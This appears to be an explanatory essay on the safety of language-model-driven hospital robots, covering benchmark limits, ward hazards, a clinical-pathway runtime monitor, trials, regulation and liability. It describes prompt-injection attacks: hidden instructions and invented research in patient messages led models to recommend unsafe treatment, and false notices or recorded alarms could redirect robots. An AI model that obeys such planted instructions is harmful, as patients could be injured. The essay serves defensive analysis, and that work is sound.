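The scoring has weaknesses too. GPT models wrote, checked and rewrote the orders and judged the responses, so they may miss the same problems. Some of the models they judged were also GPT models. Nakao and Takemoto compared the judge's scores with their own for 45 of more than 19,000 responses and found them consistent. A check that small would reveal large scoring errors but not a modest bias. They also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, but a hospital might leave it on.

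A hospital shouldn't rely on the test's trend of improvement over time to judge newer models. The newest models in the test came out in April 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The trend suggests that these three models would do better, but GPT-6 Astra refused only 2% of the dangerous orders in RoboHarm, the later test with a real robot arm.

The largest gap is that every order was direct, with no jailbreaks or instructions hidden in notices. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, show why this matters, although they tested chatbots instead of robots. They added hidden instructions to patients' messages before the messages reached the model. Some of the instructions contained invented research supporting a dangerous treatment. Three small commercial models gave unsafe advice in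 102 of 108 simulated conversations with the attack, compared with four of 108 without it. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later.

Lee and colleagues then tried a refined version of the attack on three leading models from October 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Five runs are very few. The attacker also had to alter messages between the user and the model, but an intruder on the network between a hospital robot and its model could do that. The Claude family did best at refusing direct orders in the patient-room test, so these results suggest that a low violation rate is a poor predictor of resistance to false evidence.

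### What makes a ward different

Many patients, such as those under sedation, can't get out of a robot's way, and a patient with advanced ALS may be unable to shout or press a button. Patients also have drips, catheters and breathing tubes. A robot's wheel can catch a tube and pull it out with less force than it takes to bruise an arm, so a force limit based on bruising doesn't cover this hazard. The robot needs to stay farther from tubes, and testers should check whether its cameras can detect a thin, transparent one.

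Visitors have good reasons to speak to a robot, such as asking for directions, water or a nurse, so the hospital can't treat them all as intruders. It also can't enrol their voices in advance. A robot could give directions to anyone but accept delivery orders only from staff who have logged in. This rule is more practical in a hospital than in a home, because a nurse with a badge can prove who she is much more easily than a six-year-old can.

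Alarms sound on a ward all day. A robot that stopped for each one would rarely complete a delivery, but one that had learned to ignore them might fail to get help. A robot that stops in a corridor may also block the team running to a patient whose heart has stopped. Having the robot go to the nearest marked waiting place, out of the way, during an emergency would be safer. An attacker could still send it there by playing a recorded alarm, but the robot would not block the corridor.

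Robots can create medication risks even when they aren't supposed to handle medicines. A robot that can open drawers to restock dressings may also be able to open a drawer of drugs, unless that drawer has its own lock. Robots can also do harm by being late. For example, a false message could delay an antibiotic by three hours even if the robot makes every movement correctly.

Infection control is the hospital concern that differs most from anything in a home. A robot that goes from room to room can carry bacteria on its wheels and hands, and the soft textile coverings that make home robots gentler would be hard to disinfect. If a visitor asked the robot to bring a book from an isolation room to the patient next door, a motion filter would allow it, because the robot could do this slowly and without touching anyone. The second patient might fall ill days later, and nobody would think to check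 where the robot had been. A hospital could prevent this with a rule outside the model that stops the robot from entering another room until someone has recorded that it is clean.

These hazards also interfere with the usual defences. Masks muffle voices and hide faces, gloves make touchscreens awkward, and a busy nurse may leave a session open for the next person.

### A warning from delivery robots

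Hospitals had insecure robots before language models arrived. In April 2022, the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the server that controls Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines, meals, linen and samples in hundreds of hospitals. The most serious flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker who could reach the server needed no password to create an administrator account or take control of the robots. At some hospitals, the server was reachable from the internet.

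A TUG can call lifts and open automatic doors because it has to cross the building unaided. An intruder could have used the robots' cameras to look around, delayed deliveries of medicine or left a robot blocking a lift. Aethon fixed the flaws with a software update, and there was no public evidence that anyone had exploited them in an attack.

A robot controlled by a language model on the same kind of network could have these weaknesses as well as the model's own. Isolating it from other equipment would help, but it can't be completely isolated if it has to call lifts, receive orders and check patients' names.

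Connecting the model to patients' records also gives more people a way to reach it. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that clinical notes imported from elsewhere could contain malicious instructions. Someone who has never entered the building might then influence a robot's planner through a referral letter. Goh and colleagues recommend giving a model only the permissions its job requires and asking a person to approve actions with serious consequences. Under the first recommendation, a supply robot would probably have no access to the records, because it needs only a room number to deliver gloves.

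### Clinical pathways as rules for a robot

*Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, by Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026), proposes a runtime monitor that checks whether the patient is receiving the planned care. Most runtime monitors check what a robot is about to do. A clinical pathway is a plan for a patient's treatment over time, such as when to give each medicine and which measurements to take. The researchers want to translate these plans into rules that a computer can check continuously.

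In their example, a patient with high blood pressure takes a tablet at 07:00 and another at 21:00. A robot visits five times a day for a blood-pressure reading, which should be between 110 and 140. Each tablet should lower the pressure within one to three hours. In simplified form, the rules are

$$\Box\,(\text{reading taken} \rightarrow 110 \le BP \le 140)$$

$$\Box\,(\text{tablet taken} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[1,3]}\ \text{pressure falls})$$

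The square means "always", and the diamond means "at some point between one and three hours later". The second rule can detect that something failed to happen, which a filter on the robot's movements can't do.

The monitor also calculates how badly a reading breaks a rule. For the first rule, this is

$$\sigma = \min(BP - 110,\ 140 - BP)$$

A reading of 152 gives −12 because it is 12 units outside the range. The monitor reports a separate confidence score for each alert, because a large deviation recorded by a loose sensor may mean less than a small one recorded by a reliable sensor. It then classifies the problem as a change in the patient, a fault in the equipment, or tampering.

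Clinicians would write the pathway, a computer outside the robot would translate it into rules, and the robot would be unable to change them. Someone therefore couldn't change the rules by leaving a note on the wall for the robot to read. An intruder on the computer that translates and distributes the rules could still change them, so that computer would need at least as much protection as the robot.

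The example includes one doubtful alert. The tablet dispenser opens at 21:00 as planned and again at 21:02. The monitor classifies the second opening as tampering, partly because the patient's blood pressure didn't fall afterwards, and the robot locks the dispenser and alerts a clinician. But the fall could come as late as midnight, so at 21:02 only the tablet count could justify an alert. The patient may have reopened the dispenser because she dropped a tablet. Locking it is a reasonable precaution if a nurse comes quickly, but leaving the patient without her medicine all night would be harmful.

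Franchini and colleagues have not built the system. They invented the day's readings to illustrate the idea, and no patient, nurse or attacker has tested it. They acknowledge that their confidence calculation depends on new readings resembling past ones, which often stops being true when a patient's condition changes. They don't give a false alarm rate. On a ward with 30 such patients, the monitor would check 150 readings and 60 tablets a day. If it wrongly flagged 2% of them, nurses would get about four extra false alarms a day. That might be acceptable, but only a trial with nurses could show whether they would keep responding to the alarms.

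The proposal also covers only care that someone has written into a pathway. It could detect a missed tablet, but it has no rule against a robot carrying germs between rooms or rolling over a tube. It would have to work alongside limits on the robot's movement and access.

### A trial on a ward

A hospital could begin testing in an unused ward, with mannequins in the beds and staff playing patients and visitors. Testers would put up false notices, play recorded alarms, give orders they have no authority to give, and alter a few messages on the network. They should also test whether the robot can be made to ignore an alarm, by sounding one, telling the robot to carry on, and checking whether the call still reaches a nurse.

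In the next stage, the robot would carry only harmless supplies on a real ward, with a staff member walking beside it. Goh and colleagues similarly recommend starting with clearly limited functions. The hospital would record wrong and late deliveries, entries into closed rooms, blocked corridors, refusals, and every time the staff member had to step in. Counting only injuries would make the robot look safer than it is, because the staff member may step in before it causes harm.

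Delivery records can support a fairly strong claim about ordinary errors. A robot that makes 40 deliveries a day would make 3,000 in 75 days. If none went wrong, the hospital could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. It should compare this with its porters' error rate under the same conditions. Qiu and colleagues note that many studies lacked any comparison with people or simpler machines, so it is hard to tell what the language model contributed.

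To judge how the robot responds to attackers, the hospital would have to rely on the tests in the unused ward and repeat them when the maker changes the model. It would also need separate evidence before letting the robot carry medicines or enter isolation rooms, because neither the tests nor the deliveries would have covered those tasks.

### When a robot counts as a medical device

The robot's intended purpose largely determines whether anyone outside the hospital reviews this evidence. In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2017/745 covers products that a manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. US law has a similar definition and also includes products intended to affect the structure or function of the body. Working in a hospital doesn't by itself make a robot a medical device. For example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published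 its warning about the TUG robots as an industrial advisory rather than a medical one.

Alter-Ego isn't classed as a medical device because, according to its registry record, it performs no diagnostic or therapeutic functions. That is easy to accept for carrying drinks, but less clear for asking patients about their pain and listening for calls for help, which come close to monitoring. The measurement of heart and breathing rates planned at Charité would come closer still, and would probably make the robot there a medical device if its maker intended nurses to use the readings in patients' care.

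The table sets out the main duties that apply to a robot once it is a medical device.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | For a connected device that needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components | Secure software development, protection against unauthorised access, and stated requirements for the hospital's network |
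| Updates | Regular security patches, and urgent ones for critical flaws; new authorisation for changes that could significantly affect safety, unless they follow a plan the FDA approved in advance | Continuous monitoring after sale; for most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent assessor must approve significant changes |
| Reports by the maker | Usually within 30 days for deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions; five working days in urgent cases | Within 15 days for serious incidents, 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, and two for a serious threat to public health |
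| Reports by the hospital | Deaths to the FDA and the maker, serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days | Depends on national law |

These rules are stricter than those for household robots, and they deal more directly with updates. A maker that replaced the planner's language model would probably have to show that the change was safe before using it on patients. The rules also cover some near misses. If a false notice sent a robot to the wrong bed and a nurse caught the mistake, the maker might still have to report it, because a repeat could seriously injure someone. Such a report depends on someone recognising that the notice caused the error.

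Neither the FDA's rules nor the European rules specify a test of whether a robot follows instructions written on a wall or played through a loudspeaker. An FDA reviewer or a European assessor could ask for one under the general requirements on cybersecurity and risk. Whether they do will depend on how well they know the research.

A robot that isn't a medical device gets less scrutiny. In the EU, it can fall under the general rules for machinery and connected products. In the United States, workplace-safety law protects the staff around it, but no federal agency has to review it before it starts work near patients. A manufacturer may therefore save a lot of time by describing its robot as a logistics machine. A hospital that then uses the robot for more than logistics takes a legal risk, because under the EU regulation, anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way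 that may affect its compliance, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

### Who answers for a manipulated robot

Suppose a visitor tapes a false notice to a door, the robot follows it, and a patient receives a drink that she can't safely swallow. The visitor is to blame, but the police may not find him. The patient's family will also want to know whether the robot's maker, the supplier of its language model or the hospital should have prevented it.

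The case for liability is strongest against the maker, because it chose to let text in the robot's surroundings influence deliveries and could have put a check outside the model. A new EU law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, supports this view for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes cybersecurity relevant to whether a product is defective. It also prevents a maker from reducing its liability to the patient merely because a third party contributed to the harm. A court would still have to find that following a false notice is a defect and not just a limitation the maker had disclosed.

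The model's supplier may never have seen the robot, and it could reasonably argue that no language model should be the only safeguard against a notice that could harm a patient. The directive does allow claims against the maker of a defective component, such as a model with a backdoor. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the robot contains such a model, the patient may be able to claim only against the company that built the model into the robot. Hospitals that prefer open-weight models for privacy could therefore end up using models whose suppliers are not liable under the directive.

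The hospital is responsible for how it used the robot. Its position would be weak if it had skipped an update, connected the robot to an open network, or used it to deliver drinks when the maker had approved it only for linen. Its position would be weakest if its own engineers had bought a robot body and connected it to a downloaded model, because the hospital might then also count as the manufacturer.

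Goh and colleagues suggest dividing responsibilities in advance. The developer or vendor would document where a model and its training data came from, the hospital's IT security team would verify this and check for backdoors, and a clinical governance committee would oversee tests of the model's clinical performance. These recommendations are for language models in general and are not legally binding. For a robot, the hospital would also need at least to test how it physically responds to planted notices and voices, and to decide who can stop it at night.

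A patient harmed by a robot could sue the maker for a defective design and the hospital for negligence. In the United States, state law decides most such claims, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Because the maker and the hospital would each have a reason to blame the other, the hospital's contract should require the maker to keep the camera images, the model's version and the source of each instruction, and to hand them over after an incident. Without those records, it may be impossible to prove that there was a notice on the door.
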